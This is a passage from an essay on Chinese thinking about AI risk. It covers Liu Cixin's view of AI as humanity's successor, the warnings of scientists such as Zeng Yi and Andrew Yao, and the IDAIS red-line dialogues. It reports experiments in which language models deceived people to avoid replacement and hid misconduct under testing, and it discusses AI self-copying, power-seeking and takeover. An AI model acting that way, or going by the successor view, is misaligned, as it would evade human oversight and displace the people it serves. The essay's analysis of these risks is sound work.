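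Viewers have interpreted MOSS in several ways. The Peliplat reviewer noticed that the film's first and last shots both show the red dot of a surveillance camera, and took this to mean that the audience, like the characters, is being watched throughout. *The Ignition of Species Being*, a Marxist essay on the film, treats MOSS as a benefactor that does work people would otherwise have to do together. On this reading, people submit to MOSS as they do to gods, because they expect it to stand above them and settle quarrels that threaten the species. *In "The Wandering Earth" Do We Encounter a Defection by MOSS?* treats the plot as a military warning, and its title is followed by the words "intelligent command and control systems need early warning of rebellion".

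The film's portrayal of MOSS did not deter researchers at Fudan University from giving the name to a chatbot, which they opened to public testing on 20 February 2023, four weeks after the premiere. It was the first Chinese chatbot like ChatGPT that the public could try. China Daily's bilingual report, *《流浪地球2》里的MOSS,被复旦大学做出来了* (2023), describes the film's MOSS as self-aware and self-updating, and Shine's *ChatGPT-like chatbot by Fudan team triggers frenzy* mentions that the film's MOSS masterminds crises. Lin's *Chinese chatbot to be made open source* (2023) reports that the chatbot trended on Weibo and that its developers said artificial general intelligence would arrive in the coming years. The choice of name suggests that many Chinese viewers saw MOSS above all as an impressive machine.

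Liu's influence on such names is easy to exaggerate. MOSS comes from the films and does not appear in his original story. In May 2025 Zhejiang Lab, a research institute, launched the first 12 satellites of a "Three-Body Computing Constellation", which is meant to grow to thousands and process data in orbit. Science and Technology Daily's *'Three-Body Computing Constellation' Conquers Limits* (2025) reports that the launch led people to ask whether the name came from science fiction. But the three-body problem, predicting how three objects move under one another's gravity, was famous in physics long before Liu used it as a title.

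### What Liu has said since ChatGPT

Liu did not write the film's screenplay, so MOSS's line is not evidence of his opinions. The opinions he has stated himself have changed.

On 31 May 2023 Liu was a guest on a livestream hosted by Yu Minhong, founder of the education company New Oriental. Liu said he had run out of time to write a speech and had used ChatGPT. He said it would affect society, but "its influence won't result in AI-ruled humans", as Qu reports in *Chinese science-fiction writer Liu Cixin, author of The Three-Body Problem, uses ChatGPT*. He expected it to replace some desk jobs soon. At the China Science Fiction Convention in Beijing the same week, he went further, arguing that people who say AI has no soul or feelings are consoling themselves. Human feelings also emerge from a complex system of connected neurons, he said, and a complex enough machine might develop something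 similar. Global Times' *Chinese Hugo Award winner praises ChatGPT's high level speech writing* (2023) adds his forecast that human science fiction writers would survive much as shadow puppetry has.

By April 2024 Liu thought that AI might in the long term approach or surpass human intelligence and change how people live and understand the world. He called himself a firm optimist about humanity, provided that people kept exploring and did not settle for the comforts of life on Earth (Global Times, *Chinese sci-fi literature leader Liu Cixin ponders humanity's future with AI*, 2024). At the following year's convention, in March 2025, reporters asked him whether DeepSeek, the newly famous Chinese chatbot, could replace novelists. He said this was unlikely for now but possible in 10 or 20 years. He had once agreed that such systems only recombine data, but he now thought the gap between human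 and machine cognition was smaller than people supposed, and that writers should stop comforting themselves (Global Times, *AI possibly replacing writers in 10-20 years*, 2025).

Liu made his darkest statement on 28 March 2026, on the panel with Mi Lei and two others, when he called the gradual transfer of work and decisions to AI a road of no return (不归路). He said AI might well give power back if people asked, but by then they would neither want it nor be able to use it. He thought it would be pointless to ask whether this was progress or decline, because "the subject of civilisation" would already have changed. Mi, an investor, hoped that people and machines would merge into a shared descendant. Liu thought this was another way for people to console themselves. He compared AI to an express train that will draw level with people for an instant and then, without stopping, be far ahead. Adding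 a small human part to something so much cleverer, he said, would make little difference.

In October 2026 he sounded warmer about AI. At an awards ceremony in Sichuan, he told Chen Yuanyuan of the People's Daily that most people worry about whether AI will replace or conquer them, while he "very much loves" it. Asked about the singularity, he said merging with machines was the likelier outcome, and that if people cannot beat AI, they can join it. Seven months earlier he had dismissed that idea as a comfort. He didn't explain the change. He may have been tailoring his answer to a Party newspaper, or he may hold both views and give whichever one the question prompts.

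Late in 2026 Liu spoke to 食贫道, an independent online channel. The investment firm 纪源资本 summarised the conversation in *刘慈欣谈AI* (2026), but it mixed his remarks with its own commentary, so some of the reasoning may be the firm's. Liu distinguished three routes to AI: training systems on huge quantities of data, having them deduce conclusions from explicit rules, and breeding programs by variation and selection, as in evolution. He had expected the second or third to succeed first. He thought that if either made a breakthrough now and engineers combined it with today's language models, intelligence might jump further than anyone expected. Engineers have begun to combine them. The article describes language models that write batches of programs and tests that discard the ones that fail, so intelligence may increase gradually instead.

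Liu also considered AI that designs its own successors. The article suggests that a shortage of computing power might stop this process, so that human "incompetence" would protect humanity. This is weak protection, because companies are building data centres as fast as they can and a self-improving system would probably learn to do more with the chips it has.

### The successor view

Liu gave the People's Daily his case for AI as humanity's successor in a few sentences, leaving some of the connections between them unstated. He argued that evolution equipped people to survive in the wilderness, and that the limits of their intelligence and strength mean human civilisation can never expand from the Earth into the wider universe. AI can break through those limits, he said, so humanity's grandest ambition may depend on it. He thought that future would still have meaning, even though it may not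 belong to humans.

People's Daily Online's official English translation softens the third step. In it, AI "could help us overcome" human limits and serves "as a catalyst" for human ambitions, so people still make the journey. In the Chinese, AI itself breaks the limits, and people may have to rely on it to realise the goal. Liu was more direct when speaking to 食贫道, saying that human bodies are limited and that AI may in future go into the universe on humanity's behalf.

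People evolved for life on Earth, but they also cross oceans and live in Antarctica, which they did not evolve to do. The astrophysicist Zhang Shuangnan (张双南) told the March panel that every industrial technology makes up for some human defect, engines for weak muscles and vehicles for slow legs, and that AI now does the same for memory and intelligence. He said that human bodies may have changed little, but human thinking has kept evolving together with its tools. This is a good reply as long as AI remains a tool. Zhou Hongyi (周鸿祎), founder of the security company 360, answered on the same panel that past inventions needed a person to operate them, whereas AI agents can replace the person in many fields.

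The claim that people can never leave applies only to people "with their present abilities", and Liu has himself imagined a way round it. He said in March that if he were writing *The Wandering Earth* today, he would add the obvious option of uploading everybody to a server, so that humanity could survive the disaster inside a very small machine. Such a server could also carry people between stars. Yet when Mi proposed linking brains directly to one another and to computers, Liu objected that scientists know almost nothing about how the brain produces consciousness or stores memories. That objection also applies to uploading, which is therefore not much of an option either, at least for now.

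A better objection is that humanity has no need to choose a successor this century. Liu likes to quote H. G. Wells's view that humanity must either spread through the universe or perish. Even if that is right, the real Sun will last for billions of years. Liu concedes that travel to the stars isn't necessary in the short term and that Elon Musk's plan to settle Mars makes no logical sense. Humanity could first take a few thousand years to find out whether people can make the journey themselves, and whether AI would be a good successor.

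Reaching the stars may also be Liu's ultimate goal rather than humanity's. Kaminski (2021), in *Leaving Gaia behind*, a study of space migration in the fiction of Liu and the American Neal Stephenson, observes that until recently the imperialist "land-grab" dominated stories of space exploration. *超人类、后人类与人的可能异化* (2023), an essay on transhumanism in a Hong Kong journal, says that humanity has never longed to emigrate as much as it did from 2021 to 2023, then corrects "humanity" to a small group at the top. In Liu's defence, he cites survival as well as ambition, and has never claimed that most people share his enthusiasm for space.

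### Would the heir inherit anything?

Machines look better suited to space than people because they need no air and can wait a very long time. But Zhou Hongyi wants AI to help scientists make breakthroughs in basic physics and in energy, above all nuclear fusion, because chemical fuel will hardly get anyone out of the solar system. Machines would need that energy as much as people would. If AI can find it, it might also find a way to take people along, which would greatly weaken Liu's argument for a future without people.

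The more serious difficulty is that an AI able to reach the stars might not care to carry human civilisation there. Liu's own remarks support this objection. He told the People's Daily that AI is a philosophical Other, as aliens are, and that an AI which had left people behind would itself have become an "alien". He told 食贫道 that an ant on a table cannot judge how intelligent a human is, and that people would be no better placed to judge a far superior mind. If so, they also could not tell whether it would value chess, Tang poetry, the periodic table or anything else of theirs enough to take it along. In the trilogy, nobody regards the Trisolarans as humanity's heirs merely because they are more intelligent and have spaceships.

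Liu could reply that AI differs from aliens because it learns from human writing. That is true of today's models, so AI could plausibly inherit something from humanity. But the argument weakens as systems begin to learn from their own experiments and design their own successors, which Liu expects to happen.

### Civilisation without the species

The argument then depends on its last step, that a civilisation may matter even if the species that founded it is gone. Liu asserts this without arguing for it, though his 2023 remarks on machine souls might provide an argument. If minds emerge from complexity, an AI civilisation could contain beings who think and feel, and its history could matter to them. Otherwise, the machines might fill the galaxy with work that nobody experiences, and it is hard to see who that future would matter to. Nobody yet knows which is right. Liu offered his view of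 machine minds only as a possibility, so his conclusion about the future can't be any firmer.

Liu's view also needs to account for the people who would lose that future. He doesn't imply that AI should kill anyone, and "may not belong to humans" could describe a handover in which people live on comfortably, merge with machines or die out slowly. But MOSS shows where the premise can lead when someone acts on it. Anyone who values civilisation above the people in it has a reason to sacrifice them whenever the two conflict, and would need a further principle to forbid it, which Liu hasn't offered.

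Some of Liu's other beliefs count against the idea of AI as humanity's successor. In the same interview he hoped for crewed exploration of Mars, the asteroid belt and the moons of Jupiter, and said that people who suggest sending robots and AI instead overlook the unique meaning of a human being arriving. If so, a universe explored only by AI would lack something he cares about. He also said that only the humanities can judge the basic value of human existence, which is an odd position for someone confident about the value of a future without humans.

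Liu also said that even if AI develops at the speed of the singularity, humanity has "many cards to play" and can take measures against the harm, though he didn't name any. If humanity has such options, giving up control is a choice, and supporters of the successor view would have to persuade people to make it. In March he had spoken of a road of no return. The two statements are compatible only if people act early, while they still run most things themselves. Read that way, Liu's argument is a good reason to limit what AI controls now, though he has not drawn that conclusion.

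### Other writers and Liu's critics

Chinese novelists have mostly answered Liu indirectly. At a forum of four novelists that a science newspaper reported in January 2026, Liu urged Chinese writers to turn their imagination back to distant times and distant space, and Wang Jinkang said his view was basically the same. But Wang's prize-winning novel about Big Mama places value in what a memory means to the person who has it, which no successor could take over. Its hero, Ge Liang, travels back 300 years, and a fault in his time machine leaves him a "quantum ghost", able to see the world and feel, but not to touch it or let others sense him. He will not give up the memory of loving his wife. Peng Chao takes his condition as an image of free will in an age of technology.

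Liu shares part of this worry. In March he described a possible trap in which most people sink into the comfort that technology provides, and said he could hardly imagine what human culture would be like after that. He would not say whether social unrest like that of the Luddites, who smashed machines in the Industrial Revolution, was more dangerous than a successful reform that left only a few people working. Han Song's *Red Star Over America* had also shown people submitting contentedly to an AI, but Han offers no way out, while Liu looks for one in space.

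Other writers dispute Liu's estimate of what AI can do rather than his values. Liu asks what a novelist is for if AI can write something in five minutes that is better than a human's five months of work. Baoshu told Chen Xi of the Global Times that AI "can produce mediocre works" but can hardly help people write better ones. Hao Jingfang said in *专访郝景芳* (2026), an interview with the Guangdong outlet 羊城派, that AI supplies only the food market and people still have to cook. Both were talking about literature as it is now. Liu differs from them about the next ten years but agrees about the present, and he told the People's Daily that AI could not yet help with truly new ideas.

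Chen Qiufan is further from Liu in temperament. In his 2025 essay on writing in the age of AI, he treats the technology as a theme, a working tool and a driver of the industry, and calls for new rules on copyright, ethics and authorship. He ends by hoping that Chinese science fiction can serve a "community of shared future for mankind", an official phrase that presupposes humanity's survival. Rules like those he proposes would matter in any future in which people keep some control, but they would be of little use against an AI that had already become the alien Liu describes.

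The sharpest criticism of Liu concerns politics more than AI. Chenchen Zhang (2024), in *The 'Three-Body Problem', the Imperative of Survival*, examines how Chinese internet users cite the trilogy in favour of authoritarian and misogynistic politics. Zhang objects that the novels set up a permanent threat to existence, then associate morality, democracy and femininity with destruction, and reason, autocracy and masculinity with survival. The view of AI as humanity's successor keeps the trilogy's axiom about survival but drops the assumption that the surviving civilisation must be human. Zhang's criticism applies to this view too, since it, like the novels, makes the survival of a civilisation a reason to disregard the people in it.

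Liu has become uneasy about that readership. He said in October that if he could go back 20 years, he would hesitate to put some of the darker material into *The Three-Body Problem*. He had used it as a device to grip readers, who now take it for a real law of the universe. He said he felt as though he had lit a fire he could not control.

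## Since 2023: Chinese scientists' public warnings and the international safety dialogues

Since 2023 a small group of Chinese scientists and policy scholars has publicly argued that people must stay in control of AI and that nobody yet knows how to ensure this. They have made this case at the United Nations, in the People's Daily and in joint statements with Western colleagues. Liu Cixin, by contrast, can imagine a worthwhile future that no longer belongs to people.

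### The open letters

Zeng Yi and Huang Tiejun signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war and called for a global effort to reduce it. Zeng signed that too, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a memo from MIRI, an American institute that has long warned about superintelligence. So did Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤), a former president of Baidu who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University. Signing the statement is weaker evidence of conviction than signing the pause letter, because the statement did not call for anyone to stop doing anything.

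In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a third text, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Three months later the People's Daily asked Zeng why so many people had signed it. The interviewer, Peng Fei, described it as a call to postpone development (暂缓研发) signed by scientists, politicians and business people around the world, and named no Chinese signatory. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), which gives excerpts from the interview in English, uses the stronger word "prohibition", but puts it in quotation marks and qualifies it with "temporary".

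### No reason to protect people

Zeng had given his starkest warning on 18 July 2023, when he told the UN Security Council that there was a risk in both the short and the long term of AI replacing people and causing their extinction. He explained the long-term risk by saying that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and he thought finding such reasons might take decades. In a 2024 interview, which MIRI also quotes, he said that a superintelligence would see people as people see ants.

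People rarely set out to harm ants, but they will pour concrete over a nest because nothing in their plans depends on the ants. Similarly, Zeng's machine, like Bostrom's, doesn't have to be hostile to be dangerous, only much more capable than people and indifferent to them. For now AI needs people to run the power stations and chip factories, but that need would disappear once robots could do the work. After that, people would depend on whatever values the machine had.

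The interview with Peng, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is watching superintelligence"), appeared on page seven of the People's Daily on 9 January 2026. Peng raised the usual objection that earlier technological revolutions also caused upheaval, but people ended up benefiting. Zeng replied that those technologies were tools, whereas a superintelligence might think independently and better than people. He named failed alignment and loss of control as the core risks. Alignment means giving an AI system goals that match human ones, and Zeng thought even a small mismatch could end in catastrophe once a very capable system acted on it. Models also learn from the internet, which records much bad human behaviour.

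As evidence, Zeng cited experiments in which language models deceived people to avoid being replaced, and hid misconduct when they detected that they were being tested. Researchers design these situations to elicit such behavior, so the experiments show what models can do but are weaker evidence of how often they do it in ordinary use.

Zeng wanted safety to be the "first principle" of superintelligence, built into a model like a gene that nobody can delete. He thought developers could handle false information and leaks of private data by repeatedly attacking, defending and evaluating their own models. But he expected the main current method of alignment, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training strengthens the kind they prefer, to fail on a superintelligence. He didn't explain why, but the usual reason is that people cannot reliably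 rate the work of a system far more intelligent than they are. He hoped instead that the system would develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself.

These two wishes are hard to combine. Engineers would install the gene that nobody can delete, but a system that works out its own morality may reach conclusions that its makers dislike and cannot overrule. Zeng also assumed that a superintelligence would be conscious, although the definition of strong AI in his 2021 survey did not mention consciousness. His remedy depends on that assumption much more than his warning does, because empathy may well require consciousness, while a small mismatch in goals would be dangerous with or without it.

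At the end of the interview, Zeng said it was better to slow down slightly and lay solid foundations for safety than to rush and lead humanity into ruin. It is notable that a Party newspaper printed this while the government was urging companies to move faster. The Chinese wording made this easier to print, because the main duty to prevent reckless development falls on "developed countries with advanced technology" (掌握先进技术的发达国家), and China calls itself a developing country. China Daily's wording is "those countries with advanced AI technologies", which would include China.

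### Proof and deception

Andrew Yao, whose background is in the theory of computation, told the financial news outlet Yicai in July 2025 that general AI was arriving faster than expected. He said safety mattered all the more because AI, unlike traditional algorithm design, has no theoretical guarantees (*AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). A programmer can prove that a sorting program will put any list in order, for example, but nobody can prove anything comparable about a large language model, so developers have to rely on tests.

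A month earlier, Yao had called for attention to existential risks and said that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people". If a model can deceive its testers and nobody can prove how it will behave, its developers have no dependable way to know whether it is safe.

Yao made his most alarming statement in July 2024, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, quote him as saying that people had found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". He said the cause might be the nature of the machines or malicious people. Yao also said there was no question about it, which is more certainty than his reasoning supports, because a lack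 of proof that AI is safe does not prove that it will be fatal.

### Whether to slow down

Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, whose views Logogram compares, all think AI could get out of control, but they disagree about what to do. Huang distinguishes sudden dangers, such as the first atomic bomb, from slow ones that are hard to measure, such as pollution from fertiliser and the flood of worthless AI-generated text. In 2024 he expected that within 20 years AI would be able to do anything people can, many times faster, and wondered what would be left for people to do.

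Huang has never withdrawn his support for the 2023 letter calling for a pause. In a mid-2025 interview he claimed that the letter explained why OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5, which is implausible because the company had released several other major models since the letter. But in the same interview he said that people shouldn't blunt a spear for fear that it is too sharp, but should make stronger shields. The Chinese word for contradiction, 矛盾 ("spear-shield"), comes from a fable about a merchant who claims to sell a spear that pierces everything and a shield that nothing can pierce. Huang has also asked for as much investment in dealing with the risks as in development, though he doubts this will happen. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which he chairs, has not produced much safety research.

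Huang also shares some of Liu Cixin's hopes. He says the mission of general AI is to guard and extend human civilisation, and imagines it going into space while people watch over the Earth. Unlike Liu, who suggests the future may belong to the machines, Huang sees them as working on humanity's behalf.

Zhou Bowen (周伯文), who directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and earlier spent more than a decade at IBM, wants AI safety to keep pace with capability. He calls this the "AI-45° Law", because a line plotting safety against capability should rise at 45 degrees. The two have no common scale, so nobody can measure the angle. Taken strictly, the rule would still require a slowdown, since Zhou says safety lags well behind.

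Zhou's laboratory has proposed a ladder of safety techniques. The lowest rung is training that makes a model behave roughly as intended, the next is tools that let engineers inspect the model and intervene in it, and the top is methods that let it reflect on its own values. Logogram objects that several entries on the ladder, such as understanding a model's inner workings, are research goals rather than techniques anyone can apply. The laboratory's work on testing is more concrete. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, read its 2025 assessment of current models and found that the risks it covers overlap almost completely with those that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google test for (Clark (2025), in *Import AI 422*).

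Zhang Bo doubts that full control is possible. He has said that people who want intelligent machines cannot make them obey completely and must allow them some freedom and initiative. He doesn't conclude that developers should stop. He recommends thorough evaluation before and during use against accidents, and laws and public scrutiny against deliberate misuse. In the long run he wants a "third generation" of AI that combines the explicit knowledge of early expert systems with today's learning from data, so that people can understand and correct it. Zhang thinks people will lose control of any machines that surpass them, so he wants such systems restricted. On his view, the control promised in official Chinese documents can never be complete for the most capable systems.

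### Ditchley and Bletchley

Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin also helped start the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian winner of the Turing Award, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. These are Track 2 dialogues, in which experts from different countries meet without speaking for their governments. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* likens them to the scientists' conferences that worked against nuclear war and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The group first met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, though the article places that meeting at Bletchley Park.

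The Ditchley statement, reproduced in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), is one of the strictest in the series. Its signatories believed that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They wanted governments to register every model above a certain capability level, including copies of open-source models, and to monitor large data centres. If a system crossed a red line, its operators would have to shut down every copy immediately. Developers would spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. Four of the 19 signatories held posts in China: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng and Zhang Hongjiang (张宏江), founding chairman of the Beijing academy.

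Governments met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Britain had invited China despite strong objections at home, and China joined the United States, the European Union, Britain and 25 other countries in signing a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the summit Britain and the United States each announced a government AI safety institute. Britain also asked Bengio to lead an international scientific report on AI safety, and Zeng and Zhang Ya-Qin became advisers to it. Singer and colleagues trace China's own institute to this summit, because Chinese scientists saw there that other governments had begun testing AI models for catastrophic risks.

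### Five red lines

The second dialogue took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. It produced a list of things that no AI system should do, set out in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

1. Copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This includes making new systems of similar or greater ability.
2. Take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
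3. Substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction.
4. Carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm.
5. Consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it is likely or able to cross any of the other lines.

The first line is looser than it looks, because an intelligence explosion could happen without crossing it if a company approved each step as AI designed one successor after another. Nobody has defined "unduly" in the second. The fourth depends on the damage done, so regulators would learn that a system had crossed it only after the harm. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, they acted by themselves, but whether the harm was serious enough to cross the line is debatable. The fifth line matters most in practice, because a developer cannot check the others on a system that hides what it can do.

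Thirteen of the 24 signatories to IDAIS's list of red lines worked in China, and some ran companies that the red lines would bind. They included Zhang Peng (张鹏), chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang (李航), head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. On the second day the scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials and to executives including Kai-Fu Lee, whose company 01.AI develops models. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an announcement by FAR.AI, one of the organisers, reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", though no official has said so independently.

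The lists of signatories on FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety* and in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* show which of the best-known Chinese figures took part repeatedly. Fu Ying (傅莹), a former vice foreign minister, leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. Xue Lan (薛澜), a scholar of public policy, heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and chaired the expert committee that in 2021 called for AI to remain under human control.

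| | Ditchley 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | signed | signed | signed | signed |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | signed | signed | signed | signed |
| Zeng Yi | signed | signed | signed | – |
| Zhang Hongjiang | signed | signed | signed | – |
| Xue Lan | – | signed | signed | signed |
| Fu Ying | – | signed | signed | signed |
| Huang Tiejun | – | signed | – | – |
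| Zhou Bowen | – | – | – | attended only |

### What became of the red lines

The Venice meeting of September 2024 was about enforcement, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Developers would have to show their own government that a system would not cross the red lines. They would do this with a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists, like those engineers already make for other dangerous technologies. Regulators would use early-warning thresholds, set below the red lines, to identify models that were getting close and needed stricter checks (IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024)).

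The signatories in Venice also wanted states to be able to check one another's claims through independent audits, software records and perhaps mechanisms built into AI chips. Such checks are the practical answer to Liu Cixin's chain of suspicion, and to Lin Longnian's objection that foreigners would carry on if China stopped. Most of these methods still needed research, so they asked for international funds to pay for it.

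The fourth dialogue met in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, with Geoffrey Hinton among the participants. By then the fifth red line, which a system crosses by deceiving consistently, had become urgent. The signatories stated that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", but did not claim that any system had crossed the line. They asked for compulsory safety evaluations, red lines that states could verify, and an international body to coordinate verification. Afterwards they again met senior officials and technology executives.

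Of the 32 signatories in Shanghai, 15 worked in China. One co-founded the model developer StepFun. Another was Wei Kai (魏凯), who directs the AI institute of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, one of the think tanks that draft proposals for Chinese regulators. Wei's signature may have done more to bring the ideas into policy than another professor's would have.

Hinton stayed for WAIC, which opened on 26 July with a speech by Premier Li Qiang, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. In his talk, Hinton asked whether digital intelligence will replace biological intelligence, and warned that AI might soon surpass people and threaten their survival. Hawking had given a similar warning to a Beijing conference by video in 2017, but Hinton spoke in person, at an event with the premier's backing, after three days of talks with Chinese scientists who already agreed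 with him.

The fifth dialogue, at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, turned to the misuse of AI, and Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Bengio and Russell signed a statement about it. The signatories forecast that within a year criminals and other groups with very few resources would be able to mount some cyberattacks that previously only states could manage, and that biological attacks would follow more slowly. They wanted a legal agreement, not just voluntary promises, to delay the release of models with dangerous hacking ability, and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. The statement mentions loss of control once, near the end, as one of the risks for which events in cybersecurity should serve as a warning (Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026)).

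The phrase "red lines" does not appear in the London statement, although thresholds that trigger a delay would work in a similar way. The change of subject makes political sense, because neither government wants criminals to attack its hospitals or power grid, and each can act on that without agreeing about superintelligence. The official Chinese translation also mistranslates the stakes, giving hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives where the English has trillions of dollars and millions of lives.

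Ten days after the London meeting, US senator Bernie Sanders held a public discussion of the existential threat from AI, with Zeng and Xue on the panel. MIRI quotes Zeng as saying that there was neither scientific evidence nor a practical way to keep a superintelligence from bringing catastrophic risk. Xue said that the many regional and bilateral agreements on AI were "fragmented and not as effective as they should be". The same could be said of the red lines, which no government had made binding after more than two years. The scientists were still asking for an international body to enforce them.

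### How China got a safety institute

The dialogues did influence a Chinese organisation, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Singer and colleagues reconstructed its origins from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. In June 2024, at the Beijing academy's annual conference, the American physicist Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, raised the idea of a Chinese counterpart to the British and American institutes, and several Chinese panellists liked it. A month later, at the Third Plenum, the Party leadership called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*, which some people took as encouragement.

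Several groups then competed for the role. Institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and people set up websites claiming to represent a national institute. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, and in September showed a slide at the United Nations about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". He later led an institute for the city of Beijing.

CnAISDA launched publicly in February 2025, at a side event of an AI summit in Paris. Xue's institute at Tsinghua hosted the event with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, whose dean is Yao. Fu Ying told the audience that CnAISDA was China's equivalent of the foreign institutes and had government support. It is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua, the Beijing academy, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research units under the industry ministry, so the government did not have to choose among them. As of mid-2025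 it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, while the British institute had more than 100 employees and £50 million a year. CnAISDA did not test models itself, though some of its members did.

The text that the founders presented in Paris shows the influence of the dialogues. In Beijing in 2024, the IDAIS signatories wanted governments to have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". The Chinese version of the CnAISDA text contains almost the same words (遏制危险模型分发和运营的手段). In Venice, the signatories called for "further scientific consensus on risks and red lines" and for early-warning thresholds. CnAISDA's English text includes both, and applies the thresholds to systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The Chinese text omits the thresholds and calls only for scientists and governments to give early warning (预警) of such systems.

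Yao, Xue, Zeng and Fu had signed the Beijing and Venice statements, which explains how ideas from those statements reached the founders. But the founders left out everything that would have constrained a Chinese company, including compulsory registration, independent audits, shutdown of a model that crosses a line, and a fixed share of spending on safety. The name puts "safety" before "development" in English but reverses the order in Chinese.

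### Few voices, and for whom?

Much of what English readers hear about Chinese concern over AI comes from Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng, Xue and Fu. Singer and colleagues think that CnAISDA represents a minority position in Chinese AI policy, which remains focused on growth. But the concern may be more common than the small number of public voices suggests, since two thirds of the respondents in Zeng's 2021 survey saw an existential risk and most of them never signed a public statement. The group may also have more influence than its size suggests, because a few well-placed academics in China can matter more than a long list of signatories.

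The suspicion that the warnings are meant for foreign audiences is harder to dismiss. In 2025 the American defence analyst Thomas Mahnken told a congressional hearing that he suspected there was no parallel conversation about AI risk in China. The Chinese-language speeches that Logogram cites count against this, as does Zeng's interview, which appeared in the People's Daily a month before the excerpts came out in English.

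CnAISDA fits the suspicion better. In mid-2025 its website existed only in English, and Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mostly to take part in international discussions. Some contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* also doubt that China's leaders worry about alignment the way safety researchers do, even after Xi Jinping mentioned loss of control in 2026. The scientists can be sincere even if officials support them for other reasons, and a government that promotes them to gain a role in international discussions may still learn about the danger from them.

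Meetings of scientists can also be useful before governments agree. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues that such meetings take some of the politics out of the subject and help countries reach a common understanding of the science. *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide from the American think tank IAPS, recommends publishing a summary after each meeting. If American and Chinese developers know that experts on both sides are worried, it is harder for either side to justify neglecting safety by saying that the other will.

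### Does agreement change anything?

Dong Ting (董汀), a researcher at Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua, is sceptical about this. *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong 2025), which China Daily also printed, describes the audience at Hinton's Shanghai talk nodding gravely. Dong writes that conference after conference identifies shared risks, and then countries return to fierce competition. She asks why even survival cannot unite humanity if the threat is truly existential.

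She answers that defining the risk has become part of the competition. Anyone can measure a nuclear weapon's blast yield, but nobody can prove to everyone's satisfaction whether the greatest danger from AI is unemployment, discrimination or a takeover. Countries and companies therefore promote the definition that suits them. Americans talk about existential risk from the most advanced models, which makes Silicon Valley both the source of the danger and an essential partner in controlling it. Europeans talk about ethics and trust, where they have experience as regulators. China calls AI safety a "global public good", which challenges Western dominance. Anthropic and OpenAI emphasise the problems they are good at solving.

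Dong concludes that a single global framework is neither achievable nor necessary. She prefers "competitive governance laboratories", in which countries try out different rules and learn from one another. She adds that the dangers may still be real and that, however people define them, technical research and safeguards remain essential.

Her account of motives is shrewd, and it applies to Chinese scientists as well as American companies. But the national labels fit the dialogues poorly. At Ditchley in 2023, Bengio and Russell signed a statement calling AI safety a global public good, and Yao and Zeng have talked about extinction as bluntly as any American. A clearer danger would not have ended the competition by itself, either. The United States and the Soviet Union could both measure blast yields, and they still built tens of thousands of warheads before they agreed on limits.

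Dong's laboratories suit risks that a country can survive and learn from, such as bias in hiring software or badly labelled deepfakes, but not the superintelligence that worries Zeng. He told the People's Daily that creating the first superintelligence might not require international cooperation, but making it safe for everyone would. If one country's rules failed to keep a superintelligence safe, other countries would not get the chance to learn from the failure.

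## 2017 to 2025: How loss of control entered Chinese government documents

When scientists presented their red lines to officials in Beijing in 2024, the Chinese government had been promising since 2017 to keep AI "controllable" (可控). At first officials used the word mainly to refer to national security and China's own control over the technology. By September 2025, a standards committee under the internet regulator had published a passage about an AI that suddenly becomes far more intelligent, copies itself and competes with people for control.

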